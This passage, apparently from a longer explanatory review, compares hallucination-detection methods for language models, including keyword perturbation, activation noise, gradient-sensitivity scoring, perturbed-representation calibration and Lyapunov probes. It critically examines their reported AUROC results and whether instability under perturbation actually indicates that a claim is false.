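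On questions whose facts the model knew, semantic entropy performed close to chance and keyword perturbation did much better. The exception was GSM8K, where SelfCheckGPT and the best probe both outperformed keyword perturbation. Tong and colleagues suggest that an arithmetic error can arise over many steps of reasoning, so it may not be traceable to a single phrase. In separate runs on GSM8K, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.783 alone and 0.821 when combined with keyword perturbation.

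MiniCheck is a fact-checking model that compares an answer with evidence. On ScientistQA, unlike the other detectors, it had the scientists' full profiles. When it compared the support for both answers, it beat keyword perturbation on both versions of the test, with a margin of 0.19 on the full set. If reliable evidence is available, checking the answer against it is the better method, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

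### Four causes of error

Tong and colleagues explain these differences by dividing errors into four kinds, each with its own cause and its own suitable detector.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Suggested detector | ScientistQA, known facts | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model doesn't know the answer | Confidence measures or probes | 14.6% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | External evidence | 0% | 47.6% | 7.2% |
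| Context distraction | The model knows the answer, but part of the prompt misleads it | Perturbation | 57.0% | 11.2% | 47.1% |
| Unstable inference | The model knows the answer but reaches it only some of the time | Confidence measures or probes | 26.0% | 2.4% | 20.0% |

The percentages are shares of Llama's errors, and a few errors fit none of the four causes. To assign a cause, the researchers first tested whether the model could answer correctly without the original prompt. On TriviaQA, for example, they removed the accompanying passage and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. If the model clearly favoured the right one, they drew six more answers to the original prompt. They classified the error as context distraction if five or six of those answers were wrong, and as unstable inference if two to four were.

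The hydrochloric acid error would probably count as context distraction, because the model answers correctly when the question doesn't mention the schoolchild. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be an error of wrong knowledge, and deleting words from the question is unlikely to correct it.

The ScientistQA results fit this account. Context distraction caused 35% of the errors in the full set, where keyword perturbation scored 0.794. In the subset with known facts, context distraction caused 57% of the errors and keyword perturbation scored 0.910.

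TriviaQA doesn't fit, because keyword perturbation had its best score there, 0.949, although only 11.2% of the errors were of the kind it should suit. If it had detected those perfectly and done no better than guessing on the rest, its AUROC would have been about 0.56. To reach 0.949, it must have scored at least 0.94 on the other errors, more than half of which came from wrong knowledge. Most of that result must therefore come from something other than recovery from a misleading phrase.

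The labels may explain part of the gap. The researchers warn that the labels describe how the model behaved, not a proven cause, and that the tests of knowledge differ between collections. But a great many labels would have to be wrong to explain a gap this large. Calculating a separate AUROC for each cause would check this directly, but Tong and colleagues don't report these figures.

### A trained detector against untrained ones

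The design of the TriviaQA test suggests another explanation. For each question, the model chose between two fixed answers, the reference answer and a distractor. The rival answer was therefore the reference answer whenever the model chose wrongly and the distractor whenever it chose correctly. The classifier could do well by learning to tell reference answers from distractors, even if removing a phrase revealed nothing.

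The perturbation detector also had the advantage of being trained on answers marked right or wrong in the same collection, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy had no such training. The gap between 0.910 and 0.518 therefore reflects the labels and the rival answer as well as the perturbation. The probes are a fairer comparison because they were also trained on labelled answers, and keyword perturbation beat them everywhere except on GSM8K.

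An even closer comparison gives the classifier the same kind of activations with and without the perturbation results.

| Model | ScientistQA, without perturbation | With perturbation | New subjects, without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.896 |
| Mistral | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.695 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.627 | 0.829 |

On ScientistQA, the score for Llama was almost as high without perturbation. The benefit was clearer when the researchers applied a classifier trained on scientists, unchanged, to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Perturbation then added 0.14 to the score for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen, which is the best evidence that the model's response to a missing phrase carries information of its own. These questions still offered a choice between two candidates, as the training questions did. In a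 larger change, the full detector was trained on TriviaQA and tested on DROP. Its AUROC for Llama was 0.709, compared with 0.919 when it was trained on DROP.

A chatbot's answer doesn't normally come with a rival. For GSM8K and DROP, the researchers had a language model invent one. They also ran a control in which the detector used only the chosen answer and measured how much its probability changed. The table gives the AUROC with and without a rival. (The Llama figures with a rival differ slightly from the earlier ones because some of the questions were different.)

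| Model | Rival answer | ScientistQA, known facts | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | With | 0.902 | 0.965 | 0.743 | 0.919 |
| Llama | Without | 0.866 | 0.896 | 0.754 | 0.873 |
| Mistral | With | 0.822 | 0.964 | 0.744 | 0.968 |
| Mistral | Without | 0.736 | 0.943 | 0.791 | 0.956 |
| Qwen | With | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.760 | 0.907 |
| Qwen | Without | 0.758 | 0.885 | 0.754 | 0.728 |

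Removing the rival lowered Llama's score by 0.04 to 0.07 on three of the collections but did not lower it on GSM8K. Qwen's losses were larger, up to 0.18 on DROP. The rival therefore helps but doesn't account for the whole result. The control doesn't settle the doubt about TriviaQA, because the classifier still had the activations for the chosen answer and could have learned what a distractor looks like from those.

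All of these versions are white-box because they replace embeddings inside the model. Testing every phrase took about 2.7 seconds per question on one data-centre chip, or 1.7 seconds when the program used the model's attention to choose which phrases to test. Tong and colleagues suggest a black-box version, which they haven't yet tested. It would delete keywords from the question, delete unrelated phrases of the same length as a control, and compare how often the answer changes.

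## What does noise inside the model reveal?

A program with access to a model's activations can disturb the model without changing the question. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) add a little random noise to the activations while the model writes its answer. They repeat this ten times with different noise and measure how much the answers vary.

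A model's parameters are partly an accident of training, because slightly different parameters would have fitted the training text about as well. If these alternative models would disagree about an answer, the text probably didn't determine it. Training many large models would take far too much computing, so Liu and colleagues imitate them by adding noise to a single model's activations. Adding a fixed amount to a layer's activations has nearly the same effect as changing some of that layer's parameters, so each draw of noise produces something like a slightly different model.

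The test adds noise to roughly the top third of the layers, with each value between 0 and a small maximum, such as 0.07. It uses the same noise in every affected layer because noise drawn separately for each layer would partly cancel out. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the AUROC was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with separate noise and 0.827 with shared noise.

The main case study used Llama-2-7B-chat on the same problems. Liu and colleagues drew ten solutions to each problem at temperature 0.5, counted how often each final number occurred, and computed the entropy of the counts. They classed a problem as an error if the most common number was wrong. Adding noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761 and left the accuracy at about 24%.

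### What noise adds to sampling

Noise inside the model can change which token is most probable, much as rewording the question can, whereas raising the temperature never does.

Liu and colleagues tested how far the variation from noise overlaps with the variation from sampling. They generated ten answers with noise and greedy decoding, so that all the variation came from the noise, and ten at temperature 0.5 without noise. The correlation between the two entropies was 0.58, so noise and sampling partly pick out different questions. Without noise, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1 did not improve AUROC further, but adding noise at 0.8 did.

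The table shows how much noise added to the AUROC for six models. CSQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | +0.058 | +0.027 | +0.007 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.062 | +0.021 | +0.011 |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.067 | +0.016 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.027 | +0.030 | +0.019 |
| Llama-2-7B | +0.046 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.021 | +0.016 | +0.017 |

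Noise never made detection worse, but it helped much less with trivia than with arithmetic. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the models wrote out their reasoning for GSM8K and CSQA, so the effects of the noise could build up over many steps, while a trivia answer is only a few words long. On TriviaQA, noise also raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.772 and SelfCheckGPT's from 0.758 to 0.775.

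These gains depend on choosing the right amount of noise. Liu and colleagues chose it separately for each model and question set, using validation questions. When they used a single setting for all three question sets with Llama-3.2-3B, the gain on GSM8K shrank from 0.062 to 0.034.

They also compared noise with shuffling the example questions that precede the real one in the prompt. On TriviaQA, shuffling worked about as well as noise (0.783 and 0.785, up from 0.774), and using both gave 0.792. On GSM8K, shuffling didn't help.

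All these figures combine errors the model makes with low confidence and errors it makes with high confidence. Noise and sampling give different results on some questions, so noise may well reveal errors that the model repeats when resampled, but Liu and colleagues don't score those errors separately.

### Flat facts and sharp errors

Liew and colleagues designed a test specifically for repeated errors, called EPGS (embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity). Their formal definition of a stubborn hallucination is a false answer for which

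average of D(P(· | x), P(· | x + ε)) ≤ δ.

Here x is the embedded question, ε is a small amount of noise, P is the model's distribution over outputs, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ), and δ is a small threshold. Well-known facts also meet this condition, so Liew and colleagues look for a difference in how the model's loss responds to a disturbance.

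The loss for an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. You can picture it as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the model's parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. (DiffuTruth's landscape was made of sentences instead.) A confident answer lies at the bottom of a valley, whether it is true or false. The hypothesis is that the valley is flat for a fact, because the model has learned the fact from many contexts and doesn't depend on any one setting of the parameters. Under the same hypothesis, a confident error lies in a sharp valley, because the model has memorised it from a few odd or noisy examples.

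An example with one parameter shows why a disturbance would reveal the difference between a flat valley and a sharp one. Suppose the loss near the bottom of the valley is ½cθ², where θ is the parameter's distance from the lowest point and c is the curvature. The slope is cθ, which is 0 at the bottom whatever the curvature. If you move the parameter 0.1 from the bottom, the slope becomes 0.1 in a flat valley with c = 1, and 1 in a sharp valley with c = 10.

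For a model with billions of parameters, the curvature is a huge matrix called the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Computing it for every answer would take too long, so Liew and colleagues disturb the input instead. They show that a small change to the input has roughly the same effect on the output as some small change ν to the parameters of the last layer. The slope after the disturbance is then at most about

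λ × size of ν.

This is only an upper limit. High curvature allows a steep slope but doesn't guarantee one.

### EPGS, step by step

1. **Answer.** The model answers the question at a low temperature. For "Who directed *Inception*?", it might write "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan".
2. **Mark the entity.** A second, small model marks the named entity, "Christopher Nolan". Only these tokens count towards the loss, so "was directed by" has no influence.
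3. **Add noise.** The program adds Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings.
4. **Compare gradients.** It computes the gradient of the loss for the parameters of the model's last block of layers, once with the clean question and once with the noisy one.
5. **Score.** A higher score means the answer is more likely to be false:

   S = ‖g_clean‖ × (1 − cosine similarity of g_clean and g_noisy)

The score multiplies the size of the clean gradient by how far the noise turns it, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy gradients. If the similarity is 0.6, a clean gradient of size 50 gives a score of 20, and one of size 5 gives a score of 2.

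Liew and colleagues report a score of 19.5 when Llama-3-8B correctly named the troposphere as the lowest level of the atmosphere, and 87.3 when it wrongly named Oracle, instead of Ceefax, as the world's first teletext service.

Marking the entity matters most when the answers are full sentences. For Llama-2-7B, using every token instead lowered the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.613 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.763 to 0.757 on TriviaQA, where answers are short. The method therefore suits factual questions whose answer is a name. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet extend to code or open-ended writing.

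### The test on repeated answers

To isolate errors that the model repeats, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept the questions whose answers were highly consistent in meaning. The table gives the AUROC on these questions.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Best of six rival methods | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
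| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

EPGS came first in every comparison, beating the best rival by about 0.12 on SQuAD and by 0.005 to 0.027 on the other two collections. The best rival was always a confidence measure, though not always the same one.

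The filter evidently left some disagreement between answers. If all five answers had meant the same thing and the entropy had been computed from them, the version of semantic entropy that counts answers would have scored exactly 0.5, but it scored between 0.58 and 0.76. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, the standard version even did better on the filtered questions than on the full set, where it scored 0.484. Five samples are also a weak filter. A model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 will repeat it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these errors were not very persistent.

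The results also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. The test on repeated answers used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts and could count a wrong name or date as correct if it is close to the right one. On the full question sets, Liew and colleagues also tried a stricter measure that counts shared words. EPGS was the best method in all 12 combinations of model and question set with BERTScore, but in only 6 with the stricter measure. Under that measure, it was not the best method on SQuAD for any of the three models, although its gains on repeated answers had been largest on SQuAD. For Llama-3-8B, EPGS scored 0.717 on SQuAD and semantic entropy scored 0.749.

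Liew and colleagues attribute this to the stricter measure, which marks valid paraphrases as errors. That is a fair criticism of counting words, but it doesn't show that BERTScore's labels are right. People could have settled this by marking a few hundred of the repeated answers by hand.

### Sharpness or confidence?

The size of the clean gradient partly reflects ordinary confidence. Just before a model computes its probabilities, it gives each token a raw score. If the chosen token has probability p, the loss changes with that token's raw score at a rate of 1 − p. The chain rule carries this term and similar ones for the other tokens back to every parameter, so all the gradients shrink as p approaches 1. For the hydrogen answer, which has probability 0.98, the term is 0.02. For an answer with probability 0.5, it is 0.5, which would make the gradient about 25 times as large, all else being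 equal. EPGS multiplies by this size, so it will tend to flag answers to which the model gives low probability, regardless of how noise affects them.

The theory behind EPGS assumes that the clean gradient is zero, which would make the score zero for every claim. Real gradients aren't zero because training reduces the average loss over a great deal of text, not the loss for each answer. Liew and colleagues describe the gradient's size as the model's baseline "struggle" to maintain its prediction, which sounds much like a lack of confidence.

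In a direct measurement of curvature for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors, all with probabilities above 80%, the largest eigenvalue was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors. Its correlation with the EPGS score was 0.855, which is good evidence that the score tracks curvature. But curvature also falls as confidence rises. With only two possible answers, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.0196 at 0.98. If the errors typically had probabilities of about 0.95 and the facts about 0.98, that alone would produce most of the difference. Comparing facts and errors with the same probability would remove this explanation.

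One result suggests that EPGS measures more than token confidence. In the model's output layer, the gradient for a single token is the confidence terms multiplied by the final activations. When Liew and colleagues used that layer's gradients, the AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.76 over 12 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 to 0.97 when they used gradients from the last full block of layers. However, the extra information could come from the gradients themselves rather than from the noise. *Grad Detect* (2026) detects errors by comparing a model's gradients with reference gradients, layer by layer. Across eleven models, the last five layers contained more than 97% of the useful signal.

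Other disturbances also worked about as well as the noise. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B with different changes to the question.

| Change | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.813 | 0.774 | 0.771 |
| A blank space | 0.815 | 0.760 | 0.759 |
| "Please answer this:" | 0.813 | 0.774 | 0.771 |
| "I just drank a coffee." | 0.809 | 0.760 | 0.755 |
| A paraphrase of the question | 0.762 | 0.683 | 0.730 |

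The results for noise and for "Please answer this:" are identical to four decimal places, for Llama-2-7B too. That is hard to explain unless someone copied figures into the wrong row. If the other rows are right, it makes little difference whether the program adds noise, a blank space or a remark about coffee, which would make sense if the clean gradient mostly determined the results. The lower scores for paraphrases show that the second factor also has some influence. Liew and colleagues compute the clean gradient for every answer but don't report how well it detects errors by itself.

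### How much noise?

Liew and colleagues write that the AUROC varies by less than 2% when the noise level changes a thousandfold, but their results support this only for TriviaQA.

| Noise level | Llama-2, TriviaQA | Llama-2, SQuAD | Llama-2, Natural Questions | Llama-3, TriviaQA | Llama-3, SQuAD | Llama-3, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.757 | 0.813 | 0.796 | 0.782 |
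| 0.01 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.783 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.774 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.795 | 0.799 |

For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, the AUROC ranges from 0.692 to 0.798, a difference nearly as large as the best gains over rival methods. The default noise level performed worst of the four in four of the six columns, so Liew and colleagues didn't choose it to make their results look better.

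The default noise level is also far too high to explore the bottom of a valley. Across the whole question, the noise is about 8 times as large as the embeddings for Llama-2-7B, 14 times for Llama-3-8B and 47 times for Mistral-7B, so it must obscure most of the question. Liew and colleagues' derivation holds only for small changes, so it can't justify reading the score as curvature at this noise level. They take the method's success here as a sign that the valleys are very large. A simpler explanation is that the noisy gradient contains little information about the question, and the ranking comes mostly from the clean gradient.

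The derivation is more plausible at the lowest noise level, where the noise is between 8% and 47% of the size of the embeddings. The AUROC at that level was equal to or higher than at the default level in every column. The results are therefore consistent with the sharpness theory, but they could also have another explanation.

### Rare facts, common myths and rescaled networks

If errors lie in sharp valleys because the model memorised them from a few examples, rare facts should lie in sharp valleys too. A model may have been trained on only one page that gives the birthplace of an obscure painter, for example. Liew and colleagues concede that EPGS may flag such facts as false, but argue that this caution is desirable where mistakes have serious consequences, because the model's knowledge of these facts is fragile. That would be reasonable for a warning to check a claim, but it is a weakness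 in a detector of falsehood, since obscure facts are often the ones people need to look up.

The same reasoning predicts that EPGS will miss some errors. A popular misconception appears in many contexts, as a fact does, so it should also lie in a flat valley. Liew and colleagues tested three models on TruthfulQA's misconceptions, and EPGS scored between 0.66 and 0.70. This is better than the theory predicts, and much better than semantic entropy on two of the models. But simply asking the model whether its answer was false scored 0.69 on Llama-3-8B and 0.65 on Mistral-7B, within about 0.01 of EPGS.

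A more technical objection, which Liew and colleagues take from Dinh and colleagues (2017), is that sharpness depends on how a network is parameterised. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function whether a and b are both 1 or are 10 and 0.1. If the correct output for an input of 1 is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², both versions are at a minimum, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is a² + b². This is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the second looks about 50 times as sharp.

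Liew and colleagues reply that they compare claims within one trained model, whose parameters stay fixed. This answers the objection to comparing sharpness across models, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to comparing claims, because rescaling can also change how claims rank. If the loss for one claim curves mainly with a and the loss for another curves mainly with b, making a larger and b smaller flattens the first loss and sharpens the second. The ranking therefore depends partly on the scale that training happened to give each parameter. It may still be informative in practice, since training doesn't set those scales at random, but only experiments can show that.

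### Pushing the model away from its answer

Random noise may miss the direction in which an answer is weakest. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) choose the direction deliberately in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. Their method, CCPS, perturbs the hidden state, the list of activations from which the model computes next-token probabilities.

1. For each token of the answer, the program finds the direction in which a change to the hidden state would lower that token's probability fastest.
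2. It moves the hidden state in that direction in five equal steps, and recomputes the probabilities after each step.
3. It records 75 numbers for each token. They include the original probability and entropy, the lead of the top token over the runner-up after each push, and the distance at which another token takes over.
4. A small neural network, trained on answers marked right or wrong, turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct.

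The main competing methods were LitCab, which trains a correction to the model's output scores, and calibration tuning, which trains the model itself to assess its answers. The table gives the AUROC on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and MMLU questions without answer options.

| Questions | Model | LitCab | Calibration tuning | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.771 |
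| MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.816 |
| MMLU | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.782 | 0.565 | 0.833 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.672 | 0.516 | 0.828 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.636 | 0.573 | 0.679 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.680 | 0.566 | 0.740 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.601 | 0.543 | 0.772 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.703 | 0.499 | 0.778 |
| MMLU, open-ended | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.660 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
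| MMLU, open-ended | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.625 | 0.693 | 0.666 |
| MMLU, open-ended | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| MMLU, open-ended | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.623 | 0.563 | 0.664 |

CCPS did best on the multiple-choice questions, apart from one tie, but did worse than calibration tuning on open-ended answers from the two smaller models. Its scores were also much better calibrated. On MMLU, its calibration error was about 0.06 for every model, compared with 0.11 to 0.46 for LitCab.

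Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested ordinary probes on the models' activations. These scored about 0.50 everywhere, which is suspicious because probes in other studies have scored well above chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the probes' accuracy was also nearly the same as the share of answers that were correct, which is what you'd get from a probe that called almost every answer correct. This was true even for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, where only about a third of the answers were correct. CCPS therefore hasn't been properly compared with a working probe.

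CCPS turns a perturbation test into a confidence measure. Its output is a probability of being correct, and one of its most important inputs is the entropy of the original, undisturbed probabilities. Even the perturbation features are closely related to confidence. The hidden state passes through only one more layer, a single matrix multiplication, so no other part of the model reacts to the push. If only two tokens are plausible, the distance at which the second takes over is

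ln(p₁ / p₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖,

where p₁ and p₂ are their original probabilities and w₁ and w₂ are the output layer's weights for them. The numerator is 3.9 for probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.4 for 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is thus the model's confidence in the first token, adjusted for how different the two tokens' weights are.

When more than two tokens are plausible, the push can also reveal which alternatives are nearby, and the trained network can combine this with the other features in ways that a simple formula can't. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that a larger distance and a larger lead after a push both counted in favour of an answer. But they don't report how well the network does with only the original probabilities, so it's unclear how much the push adds. They also don't score confident errors separately.

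### Training a probe to expect instability

In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (March 2026), Luan, Li and colleagues used perturbations to train a probe. They expect hallucinations to arise at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a small disturbance can change the answer. The probe is named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, a mathematician who studied whether a moving system returns to rest after a push.

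The probe estimates V, the probability that the model's answer is correct, using activations from three layers and δ, the size of a disturbance. Luan and colleagues create disturbances by swapping or inserting words in the input, and by adding Gaussian noise to the activations. They define δ as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations before and after the disturbance.

Training has two stages. The probe first learns to separate right answers from wrong ones using undisturbed activations. Luan and colleagues then gradually add a penalty whenever V rises as δ grows:

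penalty = average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

The probe therefore learns to output lower confidence as the disturbance grows. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for an ordinary probe and the Lyapunov probe. CoQA consists of conversations about a text.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | CoQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 0.760 | 0.619 | 0.723 | 0.336 |
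| Llama-2-7B | Lyapunov | 0.831 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.338 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 0.788 | 0.608 | 0.807 | 0.793 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lyapunov | 0.865 | 0.671 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Ordinary | 0.745 | 0.644 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Lyapunov | 0.795 | 0.640 | 0.890 | 0.875 |
| Falcon-7B | Ordinary | 0.633 | 0.605 | 0.654 | 0.248 |
| Falcon-7B | Lyapunov | 0.655 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.251 |

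Luan and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.2% over ordinary probes, but the figures in the table average 2.3 percentage points, or about 3.4% in relative terms. Most of that improvement comes from TriviaQA. Both probes did far better than the confidence measures tested on TriviaQA, PopQA and CoQA. For example, Llama-3-8B's average token probability scored 0.707 on TriviaQA and 0.270 on PopQA. But the probes had the advantage of being trained on answers marked right or wrong.

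Perturbations explain only part of the gain. When Luan and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA without perturbed examples, the score fell by 0.041 for Llama-3-8B and 0.007 for Llama-2-7B, and rose slightly for the other two models. All four probes still beat the ordinary ones. Using one layer instead of three lowered the score by 0.019 to 0.058. Removing the penalty lowered it by 0.030 to 0.053, which suggests that the penalty helps even when the probe has little to learn from the perturbed examples, perhaps by preventing overfitting.

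Luan and colleagues also show that the probe's confidence falls smoothly as the disturbance grows, while an ordinary probe's confidence goes up and down. They take this to confirm that the probe has captured the model's stability. But the program gives the probe the size of the disturbance and penalises any rise in confidence equally for right and wrong answers, so the probe would probably learn this pattern even if stability were unrelated to truth.

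If stability is a general sign of knowledge, a probe trained to recognise it should work on new kinds of questions. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored 0.05 to 0.18 lower on CoQA than probes trained on CoQA, and 0.09 to 0.21 lower on PopQA than probes trained on PopQA, but they still beat the untrained confidence measures. Luan and colleagues didn't run the same test on an ordinary probe, so we can't tell whether training with perturbations helped the probes handle new questions.

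Their theory also doesn't account for confident errors. It divides a model's internal states into a stable region where the model knows the answer, a stable region where it consistently says that it doesn't know, and an unstable border where hallucinations occur. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital no matter how you perturb its internal states would be stable and wrong, which fits none of the three.

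## Is an unstable claim false, and a stable one true?

A claim can be stable or unstable whether it is true or false, and all four combinations occur in practice. For example, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital every time it is asked is making a stable but false claim.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| True | Llama 2 Chat 70B names Portugal as the home of fado in every sample | A model names Queen Emma as the co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii in every sample, but switches to Queen Victoria after an irrelevant remark about Victoria |
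| False | Llama3-8B-Instruct chooses tetracycline for a pregnant patient even when researchers shuffle the answer options | A model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D |

(The sotorasib example comes from Farquhar and colleagues.)

A perturbation test flags claims that change, so it raises false alarms on unstable true claims and misses stable false ones. Anyone who relies on the test assumes that both kinds of claim are fairly rare. At minimum, the perturbation must change a larger share of false claims than of true ones. If it changes 60% of each, a change is no evidence of whether a claim is true or false.

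The shares depend on the disturbance, as the hydrochloric acid example showed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) compares seven kinds of disturbance at increasing strength. The stronger models performed well under rewording and other changes that keep the meaning, but every model failed when given conflicting instructions.

### True claims that change

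In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then added invented responses to the prompt, attributed to other AI systems, that all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the invented responses named him.

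The figure of 33.8% may overstate the problem. In the paper's main experiments, the same model was still 62% accurate on the most fragile group of facts and 81% accurate on the most robust when other systems gave unanimous wrong answers. Xu and colleagues don't explain why the effect was much larger in the first experiment.

This disturbance also differs from noise or a paraphrase because it gives the model a reason to change its answer. A person whose colleagues all disagreed might reconsider too. But some other disturbances contained nothing false. In the Queen Emma example, the added text only confirmed that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, yet the model then named Victoria as the co-founder of the Hawaiian hospital.

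True claims can change even without misleading context. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. The training targeted one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, but the paraphrases also made other models fail questions they had originally answered correctly. Because the paraphrasing model searches for harmful wordings, its success rate doesn't show how often ordinary paraphrases cause wrong answers.

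In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after giving them a list of 100 statements about things that don't exist. When the list used newly invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", models often withdrew more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Familiar fiction, such as statements about Bikini Bottom, generally caused fewer withdrawals. A switch to "neither true nor false" counted as a withdrawal, so some models may have become unsure about the task rather than the facts. Either way, a test that treated each withdrawal as a sign of falsehood would have flagged many true statements.

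### Do related facts make an answer more stable?

Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer is fragile if the model has memorised it in isolation. To measure this, they wrote about eight "neighbour" questions for each fact, on matters such as where a person worked or what must follow if the answer is right. Their score is

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m),

where p(target) is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and p₁ to p_m are the shares for the m neighbour questions. Suppose the model always answers the main question correctly and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 20% of the time. The product for the neighbours is 0.18, its fourth root is 0.65, and the score is 0.65. A single neighbour that the model never gets right makes the score 0.

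The justification comes from Bayes' theorem. A model that has learned a fact as part of a connected body of knowledge should answer nearly all the neighbouring questions correctly, while one that has memorised the fact alone has to guess. The chance of guessing eight yes-or-no questions correctly is 1 in 256, so a full set of right answers would be strong evidence of connected knowledge. That calculation assumes the answers are independent, but a model will often get questions about the same person right or wrong together, which makes the real evidence weaker.

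Xu and colleagues then compared the highest-scoring 35% and the lowest-scoring 35% of the questions that each model had answered correctly in every sample. The table shows the share of accuracy lost when the prompt contained one piece of interference, either from another AI system or from a source such as a blog or a journal.

| Model | Other systems, low scores | Other systems, high scores | Sources, low scores | Sources, high scores |
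|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

In every comparison, the loss of accuracy was about 8 to 11 percentage points smaller for high-scoring facts than for low-scoring ones, but high-scoring facts still lost 11% to 19% of their accuracy. Asking the model to reconsider its answer recovered some of the loss. For Qwen3-30B's low-scoring facts, it reduced the loss caused by other systems' answers from 28.8% to 16.0%.

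It isn't clear that the connections protect an answer. The high-scoring facts were easier and more popular than the low-scoring ones, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10 compared with about 4, as rated by a language model. Famous facts may be more stable in the tested model simply because they appeared more often in its training data, and Xu and colleagues don't compare facts of equal popularity. Liew and colleagues expect a similar problem with their own test, which may flag rare facts as errors.

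Computing the score requires the correct answers to the main question and all its neighbours, so it can't serve as a detector. A detector would have to check whether the model's answers fit together, without access to the correct answers. Such a check could easily misjudge a claim. One model correctly named Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine, as the starting point of a railway, but answered "No" when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County. A consistency check would flag the true claim about the railway. A model that had wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital might also place the country's parliament there, and the false claim would pass.

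### False claims that survive rewording

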